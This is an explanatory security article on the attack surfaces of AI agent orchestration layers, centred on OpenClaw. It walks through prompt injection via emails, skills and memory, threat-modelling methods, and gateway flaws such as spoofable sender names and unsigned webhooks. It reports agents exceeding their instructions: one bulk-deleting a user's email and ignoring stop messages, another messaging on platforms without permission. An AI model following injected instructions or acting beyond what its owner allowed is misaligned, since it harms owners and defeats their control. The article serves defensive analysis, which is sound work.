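# Attack Surfaces of AI Agent Orchestration Layers

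## What an agent orchestration layer is, and what counts as its attack surface

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. When the model's output includes a tool call (a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or send a message), the software carries out the request, feeds the result back to the model and runs the model again. The orchestration layer is the software around the model. It routes messages, builds prompts, loads extensions, holds passwords and access tokens, and executes tool calls. A language model on its own can only produce text, so everything an agent does to the outside world happens through this layer.

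OpenClaw has the largest public record of security flaws of any agent. It is a free, open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. It began in November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and had several other names before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 (Willison, 2026). By mid-February it had 196,000 stars on GitHub. According to OpenClaw, version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever merged. An analysis from the spring may therefore describe code that has since changed.

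### One message, from chat to reply

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides OpenClaw into seven components: the channel system, the gateway, the plug-in and skill system, the agent runtime, the memory system, the model provider and the local execution environment. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same seven under other names.

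A hypothetical assistant built on this plan takes chat messages, reads its owner's email, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), can write to the owner's calendar and has one extension from a public marketplace. The owner asks it on Telegram to check whether the dentist has confirmed Thursday's appointment and, if so, to add it to the calendar.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects the system to one messaging platform. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 15 of these in OpenClaw. An adapter either polls the platform for new messages or receives webhooks, web requests the platform sends when something happens. It checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, works out which conversation the message belongs to and puts the message in the gateway's queue.

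The gateway is the central server process. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one long-running gateway per machine, which by default listens only on the machine's internal address, so other computers cannot connect to it directly. The owner's control apps and "nodes", which are devices or processes that offer the agent a camera, a screen or a shell, connect to the gateway. A new device needs approval before the gateway issues it a token for later connections, but the gateway can automatically approve a direct connection from the same machine. Runs within one conversation happen one at a time, which keeps two of them from changing the same files at once.

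Next the agent runtime assembles the prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, it combines a base prompt, text about the available skills, background files from the agent's workspace and any settings for this run. A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, with optional scripts, that extends what an agent can do. The memory system adds the earlier conversation. Together these form the context window, which is the whole text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions, as Suwansathit and colleagues point out, so instructions from a stranger who published a skill appear in the same text as the owner's request.

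The runtime sends the prompt to the model provider, which may be a company's online service or a model on the owner's own machine. Back comes a tool call to search the inbox for mail from the dentist. The runtime checks the arguments against the tool's schema, a formal description of the inputs that the tool accepts. That check catches a number where a date should be. It cannot tell a command the owner would want from one the owner would not. (Many agents also get tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.)

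OpenClaw's runtime handles some tools itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. It forwards others through the gateway to the local execution environment, a privileged process on the owner's machine. For example, when the assistant searches email with a command-line program, the local process compares the text of the command with a list of permitted commands, checks whether the owner has approved it, and runs it. If the owner has set up a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, the command runs inside it. Otherwise it runs directly on the computer with full access to files and other programs.

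The dentist's email enters the context window and the model runs a second time. It produces another tool call, this time for the calendar, which the assistant reaches through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act on their account elsewhere without giving it the password. On the third run the model produces text with no tool call. The runtime turns that text into a reply, and the gateway and the Telegram adapter deliver it. The runtime also saves the conversation for use as memory the next time the owner writes.

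So one short request led to three runs of the model and two actions on the owner's accounts. Much longer chains are possible, since OpenClaw's default time limit for a single attempt at a task is 48 hours.

Most of this applies beyond OpenClaw. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Willison also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on smaller systems similar to OpenClaw, including NanoClaw, which has a core of about 4,000 lines of code and runs everything in containers (a common kind of sandbox) by default. These systems differ considerably in size and in how much they permit by default, but a defender who understands the loop in one will recognise it in the others.

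### Attack surface, vulnerability, threat and risk

Long before AI agents, Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the term "attack surface" informally for Windows, by listing features that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) places a system *s* in an environment containing a user *U* (treated as the adversary), a data store *D* and a set *T* of other systems. It then formally defines the attack surface of *s* as a triple, ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩.

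| Element | Definition | In the imagined assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *M*, entry and exit points | Methods (units of the program's code) that receive data from the environment or send data to it | The code that fetches email; the code that sends the reply |
| *C*, channels | The means by which an outside party connects to the system | The gateway's network port |
| *I*, untrusted data items | Lasting data, such as files, that both the system and the attacker can reach | The marketplace skill's folder, if its publisher can update it |

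"Channel" here means any connection, such as a socket, not just an agent's messaging channels. The same code can be both an entry point and an exit point. For example, fetching a web page brings data in but also sends out the requested address, and an attacker who controls that address can have stolen data written into it.

Entry points may also be indirect. Manadhata and Wing give the example of a web server whose public interface receives a user's login details and passes them to an internal authentication module. The module is part of the attack surface because it receives outside data, even though it has no direct contact with users.

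The definition is relative to the environment. The same copy of OpenClaw has a larger surface once its owner connects an inbox. It takes no account of how skilled or well funded the attacker is. Manadhata and Wing also prove that if system *A* has everything in *B*'s attack surface and something more, with all else equal, then the potential attacks on *A* strictly include those on *B*:

attacks(*A*) ⊃ attacks(*B*)

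This theorem is weaker than it looks, because its definition of a potential attack covers any sequence of events that contains at least one input or output, including harmless ones. It shows that each new account or skill widens the surface, but not how much that matters, so the paper also develops a separate numerical metric.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *attack surface* more loosely, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, extract data or "cause an effect". The last phrase suits agents well, because an attacker can get an assistant to delete its owner's photographs without logging in to anything or taking anything out.

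Most parts of an agent would have been familiar to security analysts before agents existed. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) examined 810 published vulnerability reports and 634 entries in a catalogue of software weaknesses to identify where attacks enter, what they target and how they reach those targets. Their list of entry points already included plug-ins, chat components, configuration files and software updates.

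An attack surface is different from a vulnerability, which NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The assistant's connection to the inbox is part of its attack surface even if the code behind it is flawless. A mistake in the sender check that lets a stranger pass for the owner is a vulnerability. The text accompanying NIST's *threat source* entry describes a threat as a circumstance or event that could do harm through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification. An example is a thief writing to the assistant to try to get the owner's tax records. Risk is typically a function of likelihood and damage, according to a NIST definition quoted by ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the defence industry. The thief's message poses a great deal of risk to an accountant but little to an empty test account.

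People often confuse a system's attack surface with its vulnerabilities, which Manadhata and Wing warn against. A system can have a large attack surface but few vulnerabilities, so a short list of known vulnerabilities does not imply that the surface is small.

### When text becomes action

In an ordinary program, the code determines the behaviour, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to find an error in it, such as a flaw in how it handles memory or checks input. In an agent, Suwansathit and colleagues write, the model's output "is itself a control signal", because the software does what the tool call specifies. The tool call depends on the context window, so any text that enters it may lead to an action.

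Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker writes text that the model follows as an instruction, although nobody with the authority to instruct the model wrote it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model, for instance to override the rules a company has set for its customer-service bot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read later, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Wang and colleagues list web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs as places to hide them. In their example, an agent asked to summarise a page finds hidden instructions to disclose what else is in its context. Indirect injection is usually the greater worry for a personal assistant because, except in group chats, the person typing is normally the owner, who has little reason to attack their own machine.

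The weakness is that a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms, and programmers largely dealt with it by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to keep the two separate.

In the web server Manadhata and Wing use to illustrate indirect entry points, the route from the login form to the authentication module is written in the code, where a reviewer can find and inspect it. The imagined assistant takes in text from five sources: chat messages, emails, the skill, calendar entries and command output. If it has four tools, which read email, run shell commands, write to the calendar and send messages, the model can connect any source to any tool, even though no line of code connects an incoming email to the shell. That makes twenty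 possible routes, where the owner may have had three or four in mind.

Twenty is an upper limit on what could happen, because a model may well ignore the planted instruction. The orchestration layer can also close routes whatever the model produces, by refusing a command or running it where it can do little damage. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the runtime has no basis for telling an attacker's tool call from one the owner intended. That seems right about intent, but a rule that forbids the assistant from deleting files works regardless of who wanted them deleted.

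Rules that exist only as text in the context window are much weaker, and they can fail without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user, asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the conversation so far to make room. By Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, the original instruction was lost during compaction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

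Wang and colleagues observe that text planted in an agent's long-term memory can keep affecting its behaviour long after the original source is gone. For example, if an assistant saved a note about an email that its owner deleted in March, the note could still affect a tool call in June.

Public lists of flaws capture little of this. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories (published notices that each describe one vulnerability) by the part of the system at fault, and only 11 (2.3%) fell under the context window. They still regard it as structurally important, and the low count is a poor guide to how exposed it is, because an advisory needs a defect that someone can report and fix. When an assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, there may be no such defect, because the adapter, the gateway and the runtime all worked as their programmers intended.

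## How to enumerate the attack surface and build a threat model

A threat model is a written account of how someone could attack a particular system and what defenses are in place. Building one takes four steps: listing the components, drawing the data flows between them, marking the trust boundaries, and asking what could go wrong at each boundary. A trust boundary is where data or control passes between parties with different levels of trust, such as between a stranger's email and the assistant that reads it.

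Analysts usually draw a data-flow diagram, with boxes for programs, stored data and outside parties, and arrows for the data moving between them. The arrows need to cover both directions, because the page a web request returns is often more dangerous than the address it sends.

The imagined assistant has twenty possible routes from text to tool, each entering at one of five points and leaving at one of four. The owner can review those nine points instead of all twenty routes. This saves less work if the owner wants rules about particular pairs of entry and exit points, such as a ban on shell commands in any run that has read a stranger's email.

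### Three questions at each boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, developed ClawAudit, a tool that searches an agent's source code for security flaws. To decide what it should search for, they drew a data-flow diagram of OpenClaw. Three trust boundaries dominated it: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools and skills, and where it contacts outside services over the network. At each one they asked:

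1. What attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary?
2. What privileged operation follows once the data is across?
3. What component mediates between the two?

In the dentist's email example, the data is the text of the message, which anyone who knows the owner's address could have written. The privileged operation is a tool call, possibly to any of the four tools. The mediating component is the prompt builder, the code that puts the email into the context window. Naming the component shows a reviewer which code to read, which an entry that says only "prompt injection, high risk" would not do, even if accurate.

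The mediating code can be at fault even when everything around it works. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harmless skill whose loader runs the set-up script before checking permissions. They also point out that every stage of the runtime has the same access to the owner's computer, so nothing inside the runtime limits the damage from a fault in any one stage. A line on the diagram therefore offers no protection beyond the check the code makes there.

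### STRIDE and the five boundary checks

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft that sorts threats into six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data), repudiation (denying an action when no reliable record can settle the matter), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one was not given). An analyst considers each category at each boundary. Zhang and colleagues kept four of the six, including tampering, which they split in two to make five categories. Each has a yes-or-no question about the code at the boundary.

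| STRIDE threat | Example in the imagined assistant | ClawAudit category | Question at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's message passes for the owner's | Authentication and authorisation | May this caller use this function? |
| Tampering | Text from outside reaches the model as a trusted instruction | Prompt handling | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? |
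| Tampering | A crafted file name changes what a shell command does | Tool and skill execution | Is this value safe to pass to whatever will run it? |
| Repudiation | Nobody can establish whether the owner or an email caused a deletion | None | None |
| Information disclosure | An error message contains the calendar token | Network and communication | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send out? |
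| Denial of service | A flood of messages uses up the owner's paid model credit | None | None |
| Elevation of privilege | A tool meant for one folder reads the whole disk | Permission and isolation | Does this action stay inside its sandbox, path and size limit? |

The threat model splits tampering into two forms because a defence against one does not prevent the other. For example, stripping control characters from text before it enters the prompt does not protect the shell from a file name the model later produces.

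Some flaws seem to fit several categories. Zhang and colleagues go through the questions in a fixed order (prompt, execution, confinement, outbound data, caller) and stop at the first one whose guard is missing. The category depends on where the repair belongs. If an agent writes an untrusted web header into its log, the data came from outside, but a programmer would fix the line that writes the log, so the flaw falls under network and communication. Each of ClawAudit's search rules falls into exactly one category, partly because the process stops at the first match.

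Zhang and colleagues left out denial of service because it generally shows only when a program runs, and ClawAudit only reads source code. Denial-of-service flaws that are visible in the code, such as a missing size limit, are still included under the nearest category. They also left out repudiation because it concerns the integrity of audit logs, which they were not examining.

Both omissions are reasonable for a code scanner but not for someone who runs an agent. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a programming agent reads a bug report with hidden instructions, leaks its user's cloud credentials and deletes the project's history. The log shows only tool calls that look legitimate. Without a record of which text led to which call, the user would struggle to work out what happened. Anyone who uses the five categories for an agent should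 therefore restore the two that were left out.

The question about prompts is also harder than the other four. Code can check a folder name for characters that would break up the prompt, and ClawAudit has a rule for this, but no comparable check exists for a polite email asking for the owner's tax records. ClawAudit's rules flagged between two-thirds and three-quarters of the OpenClaw flaws in a test set, so its categories match real defects. But they exclude failures that depend on the model's judgement, so an agent could pass all five checks and still send the records.

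### OpenClaw's published threat model

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* identifies five trust boundaries and six data flows. At *channel access*, the gateway checks who is sending a message or connecting a device. *Session isolation* keeps one person's conversation separate from another's. *Tool execution* covers the sandbox and command approval. At *external content*, the software wraps web pages, emails and webhooks in markers and adds a security notice for the model. *Supply chain* covers ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace.

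| Flow | Data | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| F1: channel to gateway | User messages | Encryption in transit, list of permitted senders |
| F2: gateway to agent | Routed messages | Session isolation |
| F3: agent to tools | Tool calls | Policy enforcement |
| F4: agent to outside sites | Requests for web pages | Blocking of internal network addresses |
| F5: ClawHub to agent | Skill code | Moderation and scanning |
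| F6: agent to channel | Replies | Output filtering |

None of these is an OAuth flow. OpenClaw's version of 4 February 2026, still online in May, had the same six flows, and so did the version online in late November. The gap matters because OAuth brings a login code in through the owner's browser and leaves a token on the disk. OpenClaw lists theft of stored tokens as a threat, but its flow table doesn't show how a token gets onto the disk.

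The table also omits memory, traffic with the model provider and results from MCP servers, although the document's stated scope includes MCP servers. F4 covers the outgoing request but not the page that comes back. That page and incoming emails belong to the external content boundary but to no flow, so someone working from the table alone would miss the main path for indirect prompt injection.

The threats follow ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. ATLAS separates tactics, which are an attacker's aims at a given stage, such as getting in or stealing data, from techniques, which are ways to achieve them. The full catalogue that OpenClaw published in mid-2026 has 22 threats. Each entry gives an identifier, an ATLAS technique, the affected components, the current mitigations and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains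 despite those mitigations. For example, the mitigations for T-EXEC-002, indirect prompt injection, include the markers and the security notice, but the residual risk is high because the model may ignore them.

Three of the 22 residual risks are critical, eight are high, nine are medium and two are low. The critical ones are direct prompt injection, skills that harvest credentials, and unauthorised commands. Since February, OpenClaw had lowered its rating for malicious skills from critical to high, and for evasion of the marketplace's moderation from high to medium, after it added more scanning. It still listed no mitigation for a flood of messages that uses up model credit.

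These ratings are judgements and are not always consistent. A separate matrix of likelihood and impact still rates malicious skills as critical. It also scores both credit exhaustion and moderation evasion as high likelihood and medium impact, yet rates exhaustion as a high risk and evasion as a medium one. If the matrix describes risk before mitigations, that would explain the rating for skills, but not why the same scores lead to different results. The reasons given beside the ratings and a short list of security-critical source files are more useful than the ratings. Reviewers can use the list to find the code for command approval, gateway authentication and four other mediating components.

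In February, OpenClaw put nothing out of scope. The current page refers to a separate policy that excludes some vulnerability reports, including reports of prompt injection that bypasses no other boundary. OpenClaw therefore rates direct prompt injection as critical but declines reports of injection alone. These positions are compatible because an injection may involve no defect to fix. Such a policy would also tend to reduce the already low number of advisories about the context window.

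Some of OpenClaw's ATLAS labels fit badly. It files unauthorised shell commands under "Erode AI Model Integrity", even though they don't change the model. When MITRE (2026) mapped four OpenClaw attacks in February, it used techniques written for agents, such as changing an agent's configuration, poisoning its memory and sending data out through its tools. OpenClaw's mapping still had none of these in late November. The choice of label matters because MITRE pairs techniques with mitigations. For data sent out through a tool, it lists human approval and limits on the tool calls that untrusted data can trigger. It had none for sandbox escape or configuration changes, which it marked as still under investigation.

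### Other ways to divide the same system

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, divide OpenClaw into ten attack surfaces:

1. **Channel input interface:** where outside messages enter, including the checks on senders.
2. **Plug-in and skill distribution:** installation of skills from ClawHub or a local folder.
3. **Agent context window:** everything the model reads during a session.
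4. **Gateway WebSocket interface:** the authenticated two-way connections to the gateway.
5. **Tool dispatch interface:** the step between the model's decision and the tool that carries it out.
6. **Exec policy engine:** the code that decides whether a shell command may run.
7. **Container boundary:** the sandbox around the agent's tools.
8. **Host OS interface:** the shell, files and network of the owner's machine.
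9. **LLM provider interface:** the exchange with the model's provider.
10. **Inter-agent communication:** messages between cooperating agents.

This list is most useful for shell commands. OpenClaw's threat model has a single boundary for tool execution, while this list separates dispatch, policy, container and host, and each can fail while the others work. The list also covers messages from other agents and the model provider, whose responses the runtime must parse. It has no entry for OAuth either.

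Chen and colleagues list nine capability surfaces, or things an agent can affect: files, the shell, the network, the browser, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, memory stores and physical devices. The list helps answer the question about privileged operations, where it is easy to name a tool and overlook what it can affect. The imagined assistant has only one shell tool, but an attacker could use it to reach the owner's files, the network and any password saved on the computer.

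They also describe seven trust boundaries, including two that are not among OpenClaw's five. One lies between memory and future sessions, where text saved today can affect a run next month. The other lies between the user and the agent, where a misunderstanding can do harm without an attacker. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails fits best here. Chen and colleagues also reviewed 50 papers and found that 17 dealt with outside content reaching the agent but only 2 with the supply chain, so a threat list drawn from the research literature is likely to underrepresent supply-chain threats.

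The MAESTRO framework has seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) uses it to list 39 threats to OpenClaw. The observability layer adds the most new material: logs that contain secrets, logs that an attacker can edit, no alarm for unusual behaviour, and a security audit whose gateway test can fail silently and leave the owner falsely confident. Huang also names OAuth tokens among the credentials that OpenClaw stored without encryption.

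The layers are less helpful for working out where to look, because malicious skills appear under both data operations and the ecosystem, and prompt injection appears under both models and frameworks. Huang's mitigations also mix features OpenClaw has with features it should have, so a defender would need to check that each one exists before relying on it.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web flaws, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. It lists risks but doesn't give a method for finding them, so it works best as a last check for omissions. One of the ten risks is the exploitation of people's trust in an agent, for instance to get an owner to approve a harmful command. A diagram of the software can easily omit this risk because the weak point is a person. Adversa AI, a security company, combined OWASP's list with ATLAS and other frameworks to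 sort OpenClaw's threats into eight classes.

### Can STRIDE handle agents?

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that STRIDE cannot deal with agents because it treats a system's architecture as static and does not model meaning or emergent behaviour in any depth. They make the same objection to PASTA, an attacker-centred threat-modelling process, and use MAESTRO instead. They then carried out two attacks on a network-monitoring agent they had built. They replayed traffic to cause a denial of service, and they poisoned the agent's memory by altering the log file it used as its history. Both attacks fit existing STRIDE categories, denial of service and tampering.

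*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) also gives direct evidence that analysts can use STRIDE on such systems. Nagaraja and Bahsi started with a model of a healthcare system in which an LLM agent coordinates patient records and outside services. They drew eight trust boundaries, applied STRIDE to each element, and added attacks from ATLAS and from OWASP's separate list for language models. They criticized the resulting threats as too abstract and said that listing threats by component did not show how one could lead to another.

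They therefore drew attack trees, which put the attacker's goal, such as leaking patient records, at the top and the steps towards it below. An AND joins steps that the attacker must all complete, and an OR joins steps where any one is enough. In their system, indirect prompt injection requires that the agent use outside sources without sanitizing them. The attacker hides an instruction in one of those sources, which could lead the agent to recommend a drug that harms the patient.

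Their assumption that data flows inside a single boundary are secure would be unsafe to copy. In OpenClaw, the whole runtime has the same access to the computer, so an analyst could easily draw one boundary around all of it and never examine the path from a saved note to the prompt.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. The seventh category is a useful reminder, but it isn't strictly necessary, since Zhang and colleagues fitted prompt handling under tampering. It also overlaps with the others, because an email that gets the assistant to run a command is arguably tampering and elevation of privilege as well. Bandara and colleagues tested AI models that predict threats from system diagrams, so their results don't show whether seven categories find more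 threats than six.

An analyst can apply STRIDE to any diagram, including one of an agent. If the diagram has one arrow from email to the context window and another from the model to the shell, the familiar categories apply to both. The claim that STRIDE cannot handle agents is therefore too strong. MITRE makes a milder claim, that AI-first systems create attack paths that traditional models do not cover, but its table for OpenClaw includes malicious links and sandbox escapes, which security analysts have known about for decades.

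The criticism that STRIDE is static has more merit. An agent's diagram goes out of date quickly because each new skill adds arrows, and an agent that can edit its own settings may add some without its owner noticing. STRIDE also has no category for harm without an attacker and no way to tell whether the owner wanted a permitted, well-formed tool call.

### The procedure on the imagined assistant

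The assistant's components are the Telegram adapter, the gateway, the agent runtime (with its prompt builder and tool dispatcher), the memory store, the local process that runs commands, the skill's folder, the OAuth code, and the logs. The model provider, the mail server, and the calendar service are outside parties.

The arrows should include everything that comes back, such as email text, calendar entries, command output and the provider's responses. Memory needs two arrows, one for writing a note and one for reading it later.

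Considering different kinds of attacker helps to fill in who controls the data. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five. For this assistant, they would be a stranger who messages it on Telegram, someone who writes an email it will read, the publisher of its skill, a person with access to its settings, and an outside service, such as the calendar, that an attacker has taken over. *SoK* also advises builders to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This assumption is pessimistic, but it stops an analyst from ruling out a threat because the model refused once in a test.

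OpenClaw's flow table omits OAuth, which makes OAuth a good test of the three questions. When the owner connects the calendar, the authorization server redirects the owner's browser to the assistant's OAuth callback address with a code that the assistant can exchange for an access token. The data that crosses the boundary is the code, and an attacker may be able to supply one by getting the owner to open a link. The privileged operation is storing the token, which determines whose calendar the assistant uses. The mediating component is the callback handler. If it accepts any valid code, the assistant could connect to the attacker's calendar and write the owner's appointments there. The handler can prevent this by accepting a code only if it belongs to a login that the owner has just started.

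Agent memory needs its own row in the threat model. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and skill output in memory the same way, with no trust levels or expiry. A sentence from a stranger's email could then reappear weeks later looking just like something the owner had said.

Once the table lists the threats, the owner has to decide which to deal with first. Nagaraja and Bahsi score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, basing the likelihood on the attacker's most feasible path. An owner might score an attacker's instructions in an email at 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which gives 16, and a malicious response from the model provider at 1 and 5, which gives 5. The scores are rough, but to assign them the owner has to explain why one threat comes before another. The owner needs to review the table whenever they add an account, a tool or a skill.

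| Entry or exit point | Who controls the data | Mediating component | Privileged operation | Failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram message | Anyone who can message the assistant | Channel adapter | Starting a run with the owner's authority | The adapter identifies the owner by a name that anyone can adopt | Match the permanent account number and reject unknown senders |
| Gateway's network port | Any program or web page that can reach it | Gateway authentication | Changing settings, approving commands | The gateway trusts a connection because it comes from the same machine | Authenticate every connection, including local ones |
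| Email or calendar entry | Anyone who can send an email or an invitation | Prompt builder | Any tool call open to the model | The model follows instructions in the text | Require the owner's approval for risky actions after the model reads outside text |
| Marketplace skill | Its publisher, or whoever takes over the publisher's account | Skill loader | Adding trusted instructions, running scripts | An update turns a harmless skill into a harmful one | Fix the version, review each update and run scripts in a sandbox |
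| OAuth callback | Anyone who can get the owner to open a link | Callback handler | Storing a token for a calendar | The handler accepts a code from a login that the owner did not start | Match each code to a login in progress |
| Saved note | Whoever wrote the original text | Memory writer | Influencing later runs | Text from a stranger returns as if the owner had written it | Record the source of each note and set an expiry date |
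| Model provider's response | The provider, or someone who has taken over its service | Response parser and tool dispatcher | Any tool call | The runtime carries out a call that the model never produced | Encrypt the connection and apply tool limits to every response |
| Shell command | Whoever wrote any text in the context window | Command approval | Running programs on the owner's computer | The approval code and the shell interpret the same command differently | Permit only fixed programs and arguments, inside a sandbox |
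| Outgoing message or web request | Whoever wrote any text in the context window | Channel adapter or network client | Sending private data out | The assistant sends the owner's records to an attacker's address | Ask the owner before the assistant contacts a new recipient or site |
| Log | Anyone who can write files through the assistant | Logger | Keeping the record of what happened | An attacker edits the log, or finds tokens in it | Remove secrets and keep a copy where the assistant cannot write |

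## The gateway and the messaging channels

More than half of the OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted concern the gateway or the channel adapters. Both are exposed to outsiders, because programs and devices connect to the gateway and people send messages to the adapters. Many of the flaws let an outsider act with the owner's authority.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) shows a similar pattern in reports of OpenClaw security problems. Of the weaknesses it mapped to a public catalogue, 35.3% were access failures and 16.7% were injection of any kind. The access failures also include agents overstepping their permissions. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and then found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

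### What the gateway decides

When a program connects to OpenClaw's gateway, the gateway must determine who is connecting, in what role, and which methods the connection may use. A method is a type of request, such as sending the agent a message or reading the logs.

A client can identify itself with a token (a long random string), a password, or an account with the private networking service Tailscale. It then connects as either an operator, which sends commands, or a node, which carries them out. Operators include the owner's dashboard and command-line program, while the local process that runs shell commands connects as a node.

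The check on methods matters because permission to take an action should not include permission to change the rules for that action. Before a fix, an operator who could run commands through a node could also rewrite the list of commands that needed no approval. This was one step in an attack chain that led from a stolen gateway token to code execution.

New devices and new chat contacts can join with a pairing code. According to OpenClaw's February 2026 draft threat model, a code for a chat contact lasted an hour and a code for a node lasted five minutes. During that time an attacker might read the code over someone's shoulder, intercept it on the network or talk the owner into giving it away. OpenClaw rated the remaining risk as medium and recommended a shorter period and an extra confirmation step. A shorter period does little against an attacker who is already talking to the owner, and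 a confirmation step helps only if the owner can tell from the prompt which device or person is asking.

The adapter, not the gateway, is responsible for verifying the identity of people who write on Telegram or Slack. The rest of the system relies on whatever identity the adapter reports.

### Names that anyone can adopt

Most platforms give a user at least two identifiers that an adapter could check against its allowlist, the list of permitted senders. One is a permanent ID that the platform assigns, often a long number. The other is a display name or username, which people recognise and an owner naturally types into the list.

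Nextcloud Talk is the chat service in Nextcloud, a suite of collaboration software that organisations can host themselves. Each user has a permanent ID and a display name they can change. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a sender if either one matched the owner's list of permitted users. If an owner listed the ID "alice", any other user on the server could change their display name to "alice" and start giving the agent orders, without special privileges or technical skill.

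The function recorded whether it had matched an ID or a name, and Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the developers accepted names deliberately, as a convenience. The fix removed the display name from the function's inputs. It also removed "name" from the possible results, so any other code that still depended on a name match would produce a compile error.

Telegram permanently identifies each user by a numeric ID. A user can also register a username and later give it up or transfer it to another account. OpenClaw's adapter accepted usernames as well as IDs, so an owner who had listed @alice would let in whoever claimed that username after Alice gave it up. This flaw is harder to exploit than the one in Nextcloud Talk, because Telegram usernames are unique and an attacker cannot take one that is still in use. But it could go unnoticed for longer, because the entry in the owner's list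 would not change.

This behaviour passed OpenClaw's own tests, one of which checked that a person added to the list by username could send the agent messages in a group. The fix reversed that test's expected result, so it now checks that the adapter blocks the message.

Dropping usernames would have locked out people whom owners had already approved, so OpenClaw added a repair tool that looks up the Telegram account behind each listed username and replaces the username with the account's numeric ID. The tool can only find the current holder. If someone else took over a username before the repair, the tool would add that person's ID to the list, so an owner with old entries should confirm the accounts with the people they meant to approve.

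By late February, 13 advisories had described this error, on platforms that also included Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, Feishu and iMessage. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the architecture, which had no shared code for identifying senders. Each adapter's developer worked from one platform's documentation and chose the human-readable field, although every affected platform documents which identifiers are permanent.

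Their remedy is a single shared function that accepts only permanent identifiers, which they write would have prevented all 13 flaws. That is probably a little optimistic, because a developer still has to tell the function which field is permanent on each new platform, and getting that wrong will recreate the flaw. But a reviewer could check one short declaration per adapter instead of searching 15 separate pieces of code for where each one compares names.

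Permanent identifiers also leave some risks. A thief with Alice's unlocked phone can send messages under her real user ID. On channels where the identifier is a phone number, a caller may be able to fake it. OpenClaw rated the remaining risk of sender spoofing as medium for reasons of this kind. The owner of an agent that can run shell commands may want a second confirmation for dangerous requests, even from the right account.

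### Webhooks without signatures

Anyone who shares a group with the owner may be able to see the owner's permanent ID. The ID is therefore good evidence of who sent a message only if the message really came from the platform.

When an adapter polls a platform for new messages, it opens the connection itself, to a server it has chosen. With webhooks, the platform connects to the adapter, so the adapter needs an address that outsiders can reach. An attacker who finds the address can send a request in the platform's format, with the owner's ID in the sender field and any message they like.

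Signatures prevent this. The platform and the adapter share a secret key. For each request, the platform computes a short code from the key and the body of the request, using a standard method such as HMAC-SHA256, and sends it along:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, request body)

The adapter does the same calculation and rejects the request if the results differ. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a valid signature, and changing even one character of a genuine message makes its signature invalid. (Some platforms use a public-key signature instead, which serves the same purpose.)

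Ten of the advisories from February describe adapters that skipped this step. The adapter for Telnyx, a telephone and messaging service, lacked the check. The adapter for Twilio, a similar service, exempted requests from the same machine. The Telegram adapter skipped the check when it should not have.

The Twilio exception covers requests from the owner's own computer, which ought to be safe, but it can also cover requests from anyone on the internet. Many people who run a gateway at home or on a rented server put a proxy in front of it, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every request it forwards arrives from a local address, so the exception applies. Suwansathit and colleagues found that exceptions for local or proxied traffic had in effect turned off signature checks on live systems.

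Twilio's exception was also a documented option. It removed the check entirely for the traffic it covered, though the documentation described it as "less secure". The fix deleted the exception. Most of the adapter fixes that Suwansathit and colleagues examined also removed code, which supports their view that the safe version had been available from the start and that the developers had chosen convenience.

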